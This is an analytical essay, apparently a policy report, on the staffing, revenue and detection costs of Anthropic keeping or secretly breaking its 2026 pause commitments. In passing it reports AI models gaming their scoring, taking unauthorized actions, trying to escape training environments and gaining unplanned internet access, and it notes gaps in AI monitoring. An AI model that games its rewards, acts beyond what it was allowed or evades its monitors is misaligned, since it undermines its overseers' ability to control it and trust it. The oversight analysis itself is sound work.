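Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, and most of the staff who had joined before then stayed. Their retention is a rough test of what happens when Anthropic disappoints its recruits. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Those two years include the release for anyone hired after March 2022.

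But the group was small. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* puts Anthropic's headcount at 85 at the start of 2023 and about 300 later that year. If the 80% describes roughly 85 people, Anthropic's lead over DeepMind is about two people. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) also warns that small headcounts and short histories make retention at Anthropic and OpenAI hard to assess.

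### Hiring before and after February 2026

The retention figures come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks people's careers. Its 2025 data also showed that engineers were eight times likelier to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and that the ratio with DeepMind was almost 11 to 1 (Fortune, 2025). SignalFire's researchers expected some of this, because Anthropic was the fashionable new company and DeepMind had many long-serving staff who were ready to move.

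SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025) reports that candidates accepted 88% of Anthropic's offers for technical jobs and 95% for sales and related jobs. The 95% rate suggests that Anthropic appealed strongly to people with no special interest in its safety policies. If safety promises were the main attraction, technical candidates might have accepted more often than sales candidates, though they probably had more competing offers.

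Retention was less remarkable, and not unusually high for the wider industry. Keeping 80% of staff for two years means losing about 11% a year. At twelve large technology companies, SignalFire (2026) found that about 9% of engineers and 13% of sales staff left each year. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because new hires tend to leave more often than established staff.

No comparable figures are available for the months after Anthropic withdrew its promise. SignalFire's June 2026 report groups six AI developers together and gives no retention rate for Anthropic alone. The limited evidence available suggests that recruiting and retention were healthy. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* estimates the headcount at about 5,000 in June, and *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) gives 5,300 in November. Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI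 and a well-known teacher of AI, announced in May that he was joining as an ordinary member of the technical staff, according to the newsletter *All at One Company*. There is no sign of a wave of resignations over the change.

About a week after the change, Amodei praised Anthropic's ability to stop competitors from hiring away its staff and credited the company's mission, AInauten's *Anthropic CEO Credits 'Mission' for Staff Retention* reports. But Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon that week, which won it admirers among its rivals' employees. The blog post *Mission as Management* describes a court brief supporting Anthropic from more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and an open letter signed by hundreds. OpenAI's head of robotics resigned over her company's own deal with the Pentagon, and a senior OpenAI researcher announced a move to Anthropic. A candidate disappointed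 about the pause could easily have been more impressed by Anthropic's stand on autonomous weapons.

Money is an even bigger complication. Anthropic's valuation nearly quadrupled between February and the November listing, to $1.5 trillion. Fore estimates that employees now hold shares worth $232 billion, or about $44 million each. The average is a poor guide to a typical employee's holdings, because at least 400 early hires have $100 million or more. Pay is high too. Hale (2026) reports in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* that wages cost the company more than $100,000 per employee per month.

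Someone who wanted to resign in protest in the spring of 2026 might therefore have had to give up a fortune in unvested shares. Most people stayed, which shows only that any objections they had to the February change were not strong enough to make them give up that much money.

The listing will gradually weaken this incentive to stay. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, and they can sell another 35% after Anthropic reports its 2026 earnings. By then many will be rich enough to leave on principle or to retire, so it will be hard to tell how many of the departures in 2027 are on principle.

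### Safety researchers and everyone else

People who work on preventing AI catastrophes are the most likely to care about a broken pause commitment. They understand what the promise was for, and some could earn a good living elsewhere but joined Anthropic because they thought it was the most careful frontier developer. According to Nolan, Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that people even "within our organization" worry about catastrophic or existential risk.

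Most of Anthropic's staff do other work. Across the six developers in SignalFire's 2026 report, recruiting and personnel staff made up 9.2% of employees, finance 5.1% and legal 2.3%. If Anthropic is typical, that is about 880 people, not counting sales, marketing or engineering. A salesperson might be embarrassed to read that the company had cheated on its 14-day waiting period, but would probably not change jobs over it.

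Safety researchers also have few better places to go. Moving to OpenAI or Google would make sense only if the breach convinced them that Anthropic was no more careful than its rivals. They could join a nonprofit or a government institute, usually with much lower pay and less access to the strongest models. Some would decide they could do more good by staying and arguing.

Staff would learn of a quiet breach before the public did. If researchers used a new model on day 10, they and many of their colleagues would know. They would also know that Amodei had made the promise himself. He spends 40% of his working time on company culture, including a biweekly "vision quest" in which he avoids corporate language, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Staff who learned he had broken his word would have reason to discount what he told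 them in those sessions. Anthropic's prospectus lists his reputation among the risks to its business.

Under the share structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), employees other than the cofounders receive a special class of stock with votes on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If breaking the promise to pause angered employees, the founders might find it harder to get their support for overruling the Trust.

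### What a few resignations could do

At the turnover rates above, a company of 5,300 loses roughly 480 to 580 people in an ordinary year. Another 50 resignations over a breach would add about a tenth, which would be hard to notice in the yearly total.

But 50 experienced safety researchers would be hard to replace, and Anthropic may increasingly need them. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models do a growing share of its research, including its safety research, and that misaligned models could undermine that work. It also says that it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned. Someone has to judge whether the models' safety research is sound, and a new recruit would probably do this less well than someone who has studied several generations of Claude.

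Karnofsky has come to think that safety policies work less through their wording than through employees who believe in them and do good things in their spirit. If those employees left, the RSP would restrain Anthropic less, even if its text stayed the same.

Outsiders, who cannot see inside the company, would also draw conclusions from seeing well-informed people resign from jobs that each cost Anthropic more than $1.2 million a year. Several safety researchers resigning together and giving the same reason would be much more persuasive than any critic on a forum. The resignations could then also affect recruiting through the people whom candidates ask for advice. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, has long recommended Anthropic to engineers. If it stopped, Anthropic would lose applicants who had never read the RSP.

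Anthropic could still fill its jobs after breaking the promise. If the breach cut the acceptance rate for technical job offers from 88% to 80%, the company would have to make 1,250 offers instead of 1,136 to hire 1,000 people. The main harm would come from which candidates refused, since those most troubled by a broken safety promise might be the ones Anthropic most wanted for its safety teams.

### The cost in money

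A breach could also force Anthropic to pay its staff more. In 2025 Meta made enormous offers to researchers at several AI companies, including Anthropic. According to OODA Loop, Amodei refused to match them, saying that would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached, and said his employees were staying anyway. Some of them presumably stayed because they expected their shares to rise. But if others accepted less money because they trusted the company, Anthropic might have to make up the difference once that trust was gone.

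The table gives a rough estimate, assuming that replacing each person costs as much as employing them for a year, about $1.2 million, and that the whole payroll is about $6.4 billion a year. The numbers of departures and the pay rises are judgments. At the top of the range, about twice as many people would leave as in a normal year.

| What staff learn | Extra departures | Rise in pay | Cost in the first year | Share of $80 billion in sales |
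|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has openly weakened a pause commitment | 0 to 25 | None | Up to $30 million | Less than 0.1% |
| Anthropic secretly broke one | 25 to 150 | 0 to 2% | $30 million to $310 million | Up to 0.4% |
| Anthropic secretly broke one and lied to its own staff about it | 150 to 530 | 2 to 10% | $310 million to $1.3 billion | 0.4 to 1.6% |

These amounts leave out the value of the work the departing staff would have done. Fried reports revenue of $6.6 million per employee, and multiplying that by 530 gives about $3.5 billion. That figure is surely too high for a protest led by safety researchers, few of whom bring in customers directly. A more serious omission is the higher chance of an accident if the safety work got worse. Nobody can price that risk with any confidence.

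### The risk from a long halt

Keeping the promise could also drive people away. Many researchers join a frontier developer to work on the most capable models. If Anthropic stopped training for a year while OpenAI and Google carried on, other companies would soon have those models. Karnofsky expected a lone pause to help rivals recruit. Some safety researchers might also leave, because they need strong models to study.

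Anthropic's partial halt in the summer of 2026 was a mild test of whether a pause would drive researchers away. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after its models took unauthorized actions. There is no sign that researchers left because of it. But the halt was short, and impatient researchers had little reason to move to OpenAI, which had just paused some of its own training for two weeks. Anthropic also had other work for its staff, and had been moving about 150 product engineers to security since April.

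Many researchers say they would accept slower progress. That summer more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, including Amodei and his cofounders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. But they asked for a slowdown across the industry, in which no rival would be pulling ahead with a better model for them to work on, so their signatures are weak evidence of how long they would stay at a company that had stopped alone.

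The 14-day waiting period and the six-week delay in pretraining are too short to make many people change jobs, especially as staff can keep working with older models. A halt of six months or more would mostly drive away the people who build the models Anthropic sells, while those who check the models would be the most likely to leave if Anthropic broke its promise. Losing the builders would probably hurt revenue sooner, so worry about staff gives Anthropic a modest reason to keep its promises of short pauses, but more and more reason to abandon a long halt as it continues.

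## What an actual halt would cost

A company that halts keeps paying for staff and computers that produce less than before, and later it sells less because its models have fallen behind. The size and timing of both costs depend on the stage at which the company stops.

### Four kinds of halt

Delaying pretraining costs the least at first. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), Anthropic tells investors that training a frontier model can take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars. A company that delays a run keeps that money for now and can use the machines to serve customers or improve its existing models. The loss comes months later, when its next model reaches the market late.

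Stopping all training costs more because it also delays models that are nearly finished. Reinforcement learning turns a pretrained model into something customers will pay for, so without it the next release would fall behind schedule within weeks. No frontier developer is known to have stopped all of its training, even briefly.

A company that withholds a finished model has already paid to train it, and starts losing sales on the day it would have released it. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that developers recoup much of a model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Each week of delay shortens that period.

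Ball's argument depends on rivals continuing to work. Suppose a new Claude would lead the market for 16 weeks before a competitor overtook it. If Anthropic alone held it back for six weeks, the lead would shrink to ten weeks, but if every developer waited six weeks, the lead would start later and still last 16. A company can also use a withheld model in its own research, in which case it loses sales but doesn't necessarily fall behind.

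Withdrawing a model already on sale does the most immediate damage. Revenue from it stops that day, and customers have to rework whatever they built on it. The company can limit the damage by moving them to an older model.

### The halts so far

Anthropic and OpenAI halted some of their work several times in 2026. All the halts were short or partial, and only the last two in the table began close to when Anthropic's shares were trading.

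| Halt | Length | Scope | Visible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's forced withdrawal | 12 June to 1 July | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers | None that stands out from the growth in sales |
| OpenAI's first pause | Two weeks, announced 18 August; longer for the largest runs | Some training | None on its position against rivals |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Several weeks; longer for some parts | Riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models, and some security tests | None |
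| OpenAI's second pause | 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | None known |
| Anthropic's delay in pretraining | At least six weeks, November to January | The next model only | Shares rose on the day of the essay; any effect on sales will come later |
| Anthropic's hold on general releases | Open-ended, announced 30 November | New frontier models | Too early to tell |

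#### The June withdrawal

Fable 5 had been out for only a few days when the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to "abruptly disable" both models, as the company put it in B2B News' *Anthropic suspends AI models after US security warning* (2026). Revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter, which included almost all of the interruption. Growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter, which began the day the models came back. These totals alone are a poor measure of how the withdrawal affected sales.

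Anthropic took in an average of about $127 million a day in the second quarter, or $2.4 billion over 19 days. A rough ceiling on the loss is about $480 million, or 4% of the quarter's revenue, assuming that the two models would have supplied a fifth of the 19-day total and that affected customers bought nothing in their place. The true figure was probably lower, because customers could fall back on older Claude models and had barely begun to depend on the new ones. They could also blame the government rather than Anthropic. Anthropic would probably lose more if it chose to withdraw a model that customers had used for months.

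#### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's August pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, but the company also gave another reason. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had concluded that an unreleased model called Astra posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. Its safety policy committed it to pausing development at that level. So OpenAI appears to have kept a written promise to pause, though it would have been under pressure to stop anyway after the embarrassing break-in.

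Research, work on customer products and smaller training runs continued during OpenAI's pause. The largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold when the company announced the pause. OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost" but gave no amount. Outside experts estimated that the computing used to investigate the break-in cost $4 million to $15 million, a small sum for a company of its size.

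The new safeguards may well set OpenAI back more than the two-week pause did. OpenAI expects them to add 20% on average to the computing needed for some parts of training. With a fixed number of machines, that is like losing a sixth of the capacity for this work (1 − 1/1.2), or almost nine weeks a year. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI can add capacity by buying more machines but can't recover the time it lost in the pause.

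The pause did not visibly set OpenAI back. By late October Astra was out, and Mowshowitz listed it among the reasons Anthropic had struggled against its rivals in the third quarter.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that the company's second pause, which lasted 11 days, came after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause covered training and evaluation of the most capable models, so it was the closest of these cases to a full stop in training. It was too short to show much about what a longer one would cost.

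#### Anthropic's summer pause

Anthropic stopped less than the headlines suggested. Nolan reported that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, but the company's own account, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), describes a narrower pause. Anthropic paused the higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of practice tasks with automatic scoring, while it built a classifier to catch models trying to break out of them. It also stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own. By 31 August most reinforcement learning was running again, though some of the riskier environments remained paused pending a manual review or a better classifier.

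The pause does not seem to have delayed releases for long, since Anthropic had released a new model, Claude Haiku 5.5, by 7 October. But OpenAI had stopped some of its training in the same month, so neither company could gain much on the other. These weeks are therefore weak evidence of what a company would lose by halting alone.

Anthropic had slowed itself down in other ways that spring. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model learned to game its scoring. In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Product teams put off most new features, and some researchers temporarily left pretraining and reinforcement learning to work on security. Most teams had returned to their usual work by early summer.

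Sales that quarter grew faster than in any other quarter of the year. That offers limited reassurance, because a company's spring sales depend mainly on models it built earlier. Any sales lost because of the spring's work would have appeared in the summer, during the weak period that Mowshowitz partly blames for the slower third quarter, though he does not connect the two. A halt can still cost a company a lot of money without affecting that quarter's accounts.

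#### The delay in pretraining

Anthropic's six-week delay is a better test of a unilateral halt, because OpenAI and Google have apparently not delayed their pretraining to match. Six weeks matters because the leads are small. Amodei puts the American lead over even Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, in a passage StanislavKrym quotes. If Anthropic led by three months and lost the full six weeks, it would give up nearly half its lead. It will probably lose less than six weeks, since its other research continues.

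A week's pause now means more lost progress than it used to. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. If rivals have sped up as much, a company that stops for six weeks falls about as far behind as it would have in twelve weeks at the old pace.

According to Nolan, the company is also moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, where it had already moved dozens of other technical staff. At about $1.2 million each, 100 employees cost $120 million a year, which Anthropic can easily afford. Losing their work on the next model is probably the larger sacrifice. The company says that in return it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

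Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice. The delay in pretraining seems to be an example of the first, since Amodei says no incident prompted it.

### Why six months would not cost 80% of revenue

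According to Anthropic's prospectus, models released in the six months to September 2026 earned more than 80% of third-quarter revenue. This does not show that Anthropic would have lost 80% of its sales if it had released nothing in those six months.

That would be true only if every customer who bought a new model would otherwise have bought nothing from Anthropic. Many of them were already customers and switched from older models. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, so models released before April earned at most $3.4 billion of it. Those models had earned $4.7 billion in the first quarter, when they were the only ones on sale. Their sales fell by at least $1.3 billion while the company's total more than tripled.

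We can only guess what Anthropic would have earned without the new models. If sales had stayed at $4.7 billion a quarter, it would have lost 72% of its third-quarter revenue, which is close to 80%. If sales had kept growing at 48% a quarter, as they did in late 2025, they would have reached $10.3 billion, and the loss would have been 39%. Customers might also have left for OpenAI or Google, which would have increased the loss. A halt on releases in those six months would therefore have been very expensive, mainly because demand for AI was growing so fast.

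Growth has since slowed, so Anthropic now has less to lose in proportion to its size. A Chinese market report, 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026), cites an estimate by the analyst Jeff Pu that annualized sales grew by about 10% in November. The table assumes that if Anthropic kept releasing models, sales would start at $80 billion a year and grow at this pace for six months, bringing in $56.6 billion over that period. The three rows are guesses about what would happen if it released nothing new but kept selling its current models.

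| Sales during the halt | Revenue over six months | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Grow by 5% a month | $47.6 billion | $9.0 billion (16%) |
| Stay flat | $40.0 billion | $16.6 billion (29%) |
| Shrink by 5% a month | $33.6 billion | $23.0 billion (41%) |

The middle row is perhaps the most reasonable for a company whose rivals keep releasing models. A six-week halt with flat sales would cost about $1.2 billion while it lasted. The cost rises much faster than the length of the halt, because each month's missing growth is added to the last.

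These amounts leave out what happens after the halt. If sales stayed flat, Anthropic would end the six months selling 44% less per month than it otherwise would have, and it would need time to win that business back. But if it had only withheld releases, it could have kept training, and might then release a much better model than it had when the halt began.

The losses from a six-month delay in pretraining would start later and would probably be smaller, because Anthropic could keep improving its existing models with reinforcement learning and selling the results. A halt to all training would rule that out, so it would cost about as much as the table suggests, after a short lag while the company released whatever it had already finished.

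### Computing commitments

Reports differ widely on how much Anthropic has promised to spend on computing. One figure is $265.6 billion. Mowshowitz, working from the October filing, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. By the day of the listing, EconoTimes was reporting $900.9 billion in committed infrastructure spending, citing the prospectus.

These figures probably measure different things. Companies usually give separate figures for purchases they can't cancel, leases that have not yet begun, and contracts signed after the date of the accounts. The smallest figure is likely to be one of these categories, while the larger two look like attempts to total all the categories at different dates. This is inferred from how such filings normally work, so an assessor should check the notes to the accounts before relying on any of the three figures.

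The choice of figure matters a great deal in a long halt. If the payments were spread evenly over ten years, which is only an illustration, $265.6 billion would come to about $27 billion a year and $900.9 billion to about $90 billion. Anthropic could pay $27 billion a year from its current sales of $80 billion, but $90 billion would exceed its revenue, so it would have to grow to meet its obligations.

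Anthropic has large cash reserves. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand in October. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* that the total raise was $119.5 billion, well above the $81 billion first reported for the offering. The two sums together would cover about 94% of the smallest figure for the company's commitments, or about 28% of the largest. A lack of cash would therefore not force Anthropic to end a halt of six weeks or even six months, though it might well force an end to one lasting several years.

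In a short halt, Anthropic's computing commitments could even help. While computing stays scarce, the company could use the machines from a stopped training run to serve customers, and rent fewer extra machines at short-term prices. If the halt lasted until customers began to leave for better models, Anthropic would have more machines than it needed, though it might be able to sublet some to a competitor.

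### The share price on 30 November

Anthropic's shares rose on the day Amodei announced the delay, and some people took this as a sign that investors didn't mind, or even approved. Reuters reported a rise of about 8% in early trading, to $98.85, in a story that The Straits Times carried. Other outlets gave figures from 7% to 16%.

The figures are mostly compatible because they come from different times of day. 金融界 reports a rise of 8.85% to $100.015 about 15 minutes after the market opened. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) reports the rise at the close, to $106.45. All three imply a previous close of about $92.

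The rise is poor evidence about the cost of a halt. The same morning, investors were hearing rumors that Anthropic's November sales had beaten expectations, a much more ordinary reason for a share price to rise. Technology shares also rose, with the Nasdaq index gaining 1.45%. Anthropic's shares had already climbed 11% on the previous trading day, before the essay came out. They rose 44% in a matter of days from a low of $73.85 the week before, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). An effect of one or two percent would be undetectable amid price swings that large.

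Part of the news was also already public. Eleven days earlier, EconoTimes had reported, citing the prospectus, that Anthropic had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month to protect it from theft. This was very probably the same delay. On 30 November, investors who had read the filing learned that the delay would last at least six weeks, and learned about the waiting period, the hold on releases and the transfer of staff.

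The size of the move is another reason for doubt. By the close, the company's value had risen by roughly $190 billion, more than twice its annual sales. A six-week delay in one training run could hardly change the value that much, up or down. We can conclude only that the announcement did not frighten investors enough to outweigh the good news. They could react very differently if Anthropic announced a six-month halt to all releases.

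### Stopping for good

Some critics want Anthropic to stop developing frontier models, whatever its rivals do, and to tell the world why. They call this SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander argued against the idea in *Against SURA*. Häggström, who supports it, recommends two replies, one by Mowshowitz and one by Ethereum cofounder Vitalik Buterin.

A permanent halt would slowly bring the business close to collapse. Anthropic would keep selling its current models for a while. If sales then shrank by 5% a month, they would be down by 46% after a year and 71% after two, while the company would still have to pay its computing bills. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus as saying that recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Shareholders who invested in that plan would lose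 most of the value of a company worth about $1.3 trillion.

Häggström thinks lost revenue is the wrong cost to count, because a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or prevent that, without waiting for guarantees from its competitors. On this view, no loss of revenue could justify continuing. Amodei's reasons for rejecting a stop, the threat from authoritarian states and the loss of AI's benefits, also concern harm to the world rather than to Anthropic.

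They disagree most about what the world would gain from Anthropic's sacrifice. If American developers are only a few months apart, a halt by one of them would slow the frontier by a few months at most, unless others followed. Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, but he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

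The case for stopping alone therefore depends heavily on the second half of the slogan. Anyone can publish a warning, but one from a company that gave up a trillion-dollar business to make it would be very hard to dismiss as marketing. The size of that loss might persuade governments and rivals to act. If they did, Anthropic would lose less, since nobody would be overtaking it. If they didn't, it would have given up nearly everything for a short delay.

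Anthropic's directors would have some legal room to risk a halt. According to EconoTimes, the prospectus warns investors that directors must weigh shareholders' interests against the company's public purpose and the people its work affects, and that these may conflict.

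## How outsiders could detect a quiet breach

A company that secretly breaks a promise to pause avoids the losses a halt would cause, and it loses no trust until someone finds out. Anthropic's expected loss from a quiet breach is therefore the loss it would suffer if discovered, multiplied by the chance of discovery. That chance differs a lot between promises, and three of them cover most of the range: the 14-day waiting period, the delay in pretraining, and the hold on releases until safeguards improve.

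### The 14-day wait

To prove that Anthropic broke the waiting period, an outsider would need to know when training ended and when staff first used the new model for capabilities research. Anthropic is unlikely to publish either date, because it treats information about training as commercially sensitive.

Suppose training ends on 1 March, researchers start using the model to design its successor on 11 March, and Anthropic releases it on 20 April. The public sees only the release, 50 days after training, just as it would have if the researchers had waited until 15 March as promised. A very early release would not show whether Anthropic broke the promise either, because Anthropic is allowed to sell a new model during the two weeks.

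The end of training is also hard to pin down. It is unclear whether the wait starts after pretraining or after reinforcement learning. Developers also save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and a late checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the finished model. If researchers used one in the last week of training, the wait would not yet have begun under a literal reading.

A breach would not show up in the speed of Anthropic's progress. Starting four days early would bring the next model forward by four days at most, too small a change to detect with a measurement as imprecise as METR's. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, using internal data, estimated the company's rate of progress at 1.1 to 2.9 times its earlier rate, depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks.

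Inside the company, the evidence should be much clearer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a plan to reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company keeps central logs of all critical AI development and uses AI to search them for problems, including worrying behavior by its own staff. If Anthropic gets there, the logs would show who ran the new model on day 10, but Anthropic would hold them, and it would be the one that had broken the promise.

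Someone would also have to work out what those jobs were for. Safety researchers may use the new model from the first day, so heavy use on day 10 could be proper. A project that makes a model better at finding bugs in training code could count as either safety or capabilities research.

### The delay in pretraining

Anthropic would find it harder to hide an early start to pretraining. A frontier run uses a huge number of chips for weeks or months, and the engineers running it would know at once. The companies that rent machines to Anthropic could probably see that the machines were busy, though usually not what they were running.

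Heavy computer use is weak evidence of a breach, because Anthropic can use its machines to serve customers or improve existing models while pretraining is paused. It also needs trial runs to plan a large pretraining run, and a big trial can look much like the start of the full run.

Outside estimates of computing use have the same weakness. Researchers can base them on power contracts, chip purchases and satellite pictures of data centers, but these mainly show how much capacity a company has. Anthropic was so short of capacity in the third quarter that its machines would presumably have been fully used with or without a pretraining run. The estimates might expose a secret run that lasted a year, but they would be unlikely to expose one that began a few weeks early.

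The release date gives a later clue. If pretraining began on 2 January and took three months, and further training and testing took two more, the model would be ready in early June. Releasing a newly pretrained model in February would suggest that pretraining had begun before 2 January. Anthropic could answer that the run had been unusually short, or that it had built the model by training an older one further.

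### Safeguards before release

Everyone can see when Anthropic releases a model to the public. Independent testers can then try to get past the classifiers that screen for misuse, and would probably find any serious weakness within days or weeks.

It would be harder to show that the release broke a promise. Amodei said Anthropic would hold back new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers, but he set no standard for the improvement. If testers beat the new classifiers in the first week, Anthropic could reply that the new classifiers were still better than the old ones. It could also release the model to a few hundred chosen customers and say this was not a general release.

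The RSP offers a slightly firmer test. Anthropic plans to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the first version it built for ASL-3. Testers could compare a new model's resistance to attack with published results for that version. But Anthropic says it cannot guarantee robustness against attackers who keep adapting, so a successful attack would not by itself prove a breach.

The table sets out the three cases. The last column is a judgment that allows for leaks and for evaluators inside the company.

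| Promise | Trace of a breach | Who could see it first | When the public might learn | Innocent explanation | Chance of discovery within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Logs of research jobs, read against the date training ended | Researchers, then embedded evaluators | Months later, or never | Safety research; a different starting date; a model that does not "advance the frontier" | 10 to 40% |
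| Delay in pretraining until January | A very large computing job in December; later, a model that arrives too soon | Engineers, embedded evaluators, perhaps computing suppliers | After two months or more | Trial runs; customer use; further training of an older model | 30 to 70% |
| Hold on general releases until classifiers improve | A model on general sale with weak classifiers | Any user or tester | Within hours for the release, days or weeks for the weakness | The classifiers did improve; attackers adapted; the release was limited | Over 90% for the release, perhaps 50% for agreement that it was a breach |

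### Embedded evaluators

The waiting period depends on people inside the company to report a breach, and only embedded evaluators have that as their job. In September, when Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them, he wrote that they would verify that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and desks and can use much the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

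These evaluators could probably find out when training ended by asking. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators observing models during training, following the decisions about them and speaking directly to employees. METR has already used similar information. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one of the most useful dates in METR's November assessment was the day each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. That date would help an evaluator narrow down when training ended, though it is not the same day.

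An evaluator who had the usage logs and the date training ended could do most of the work of checking a two-week wait in a day or two. Six people cannot follow the work of 5,300, and this check is only a small part of their job, but the greater danger is that nobody asks them to do it.

#### What evaluators may publish

EconoTimes reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require METR to remove certain categories of sensitive information. The two sides set the categories in advance, and Anthropic decides what falls within them. Anthropic gives computing and training information as examples of what it considers too commercially sensitive to publish, and most of the evidence that it had broken its promise to pause would be information of this kind.

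METR might therefore be able to say that Anthropic had started its research early, but not on what date or with which model. Such a statement would still be very damaging, since METR would have little reason to invent it. But Anthropic could dispute the finding, and readers would have no way to check who was right.

#### Whether they are independent enough

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with ties like these would have to withdraw from an audit.

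METR's lack of authority matters less for detecting a breach than for preventing one, because a witness does not need the power to stop anything. Anthropic could end METR's access, but people would notice, and it would look terrible if METR had recently asked about the waiting period. The social ties are more worrying, because an evaluator might give friends the benefit of the doubt in borderline cases, which most breaches of the waiting period would be.

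Some evaluators depend on Anthropic's money more than others. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR had also raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August. Anthropic does pay Accenture for its work, although it says pooled or government funding would be better, Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years, so Accenture has a lot of business to lose by embarrassing its client.

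Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a different objection: talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature given the state of the science, because companies do not make standardized claims about risk that outsiders could clearly confirm or refute. This is a strong objection to auditing a claim that a model is safe. It is much weaker for the waiting period, since an evaluator can count days without a theory of how AI might escape control. If Anthropic defined its terms, the wait would be among its easiest promises to verify.

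### METR's two reviews of autumn 2026

The October review covered the section on misalignment in Anthropic's August Risk Report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Misalignment is the danger that Anthropic's models pursue goals nobody intended. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and did not have an employee's access. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, and they made only minor changes in response to its comments.

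They thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such damage. They considered the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence. Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

That last finding also matters for detecting a quiet breach, because evaluators would be relying on the company's records. In March, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and METR reports that this turned up several new vulnerabilities. Those systems monitor AI agents rather than human researchers, but gaps in one set of logs are a reason to check the others.

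METR had much better access for its November assessment. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much faster the company's models were improving. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied benchmark scores, computing power used for training, headcount and AI use. They could not try the unreleased models and had not asked to. Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

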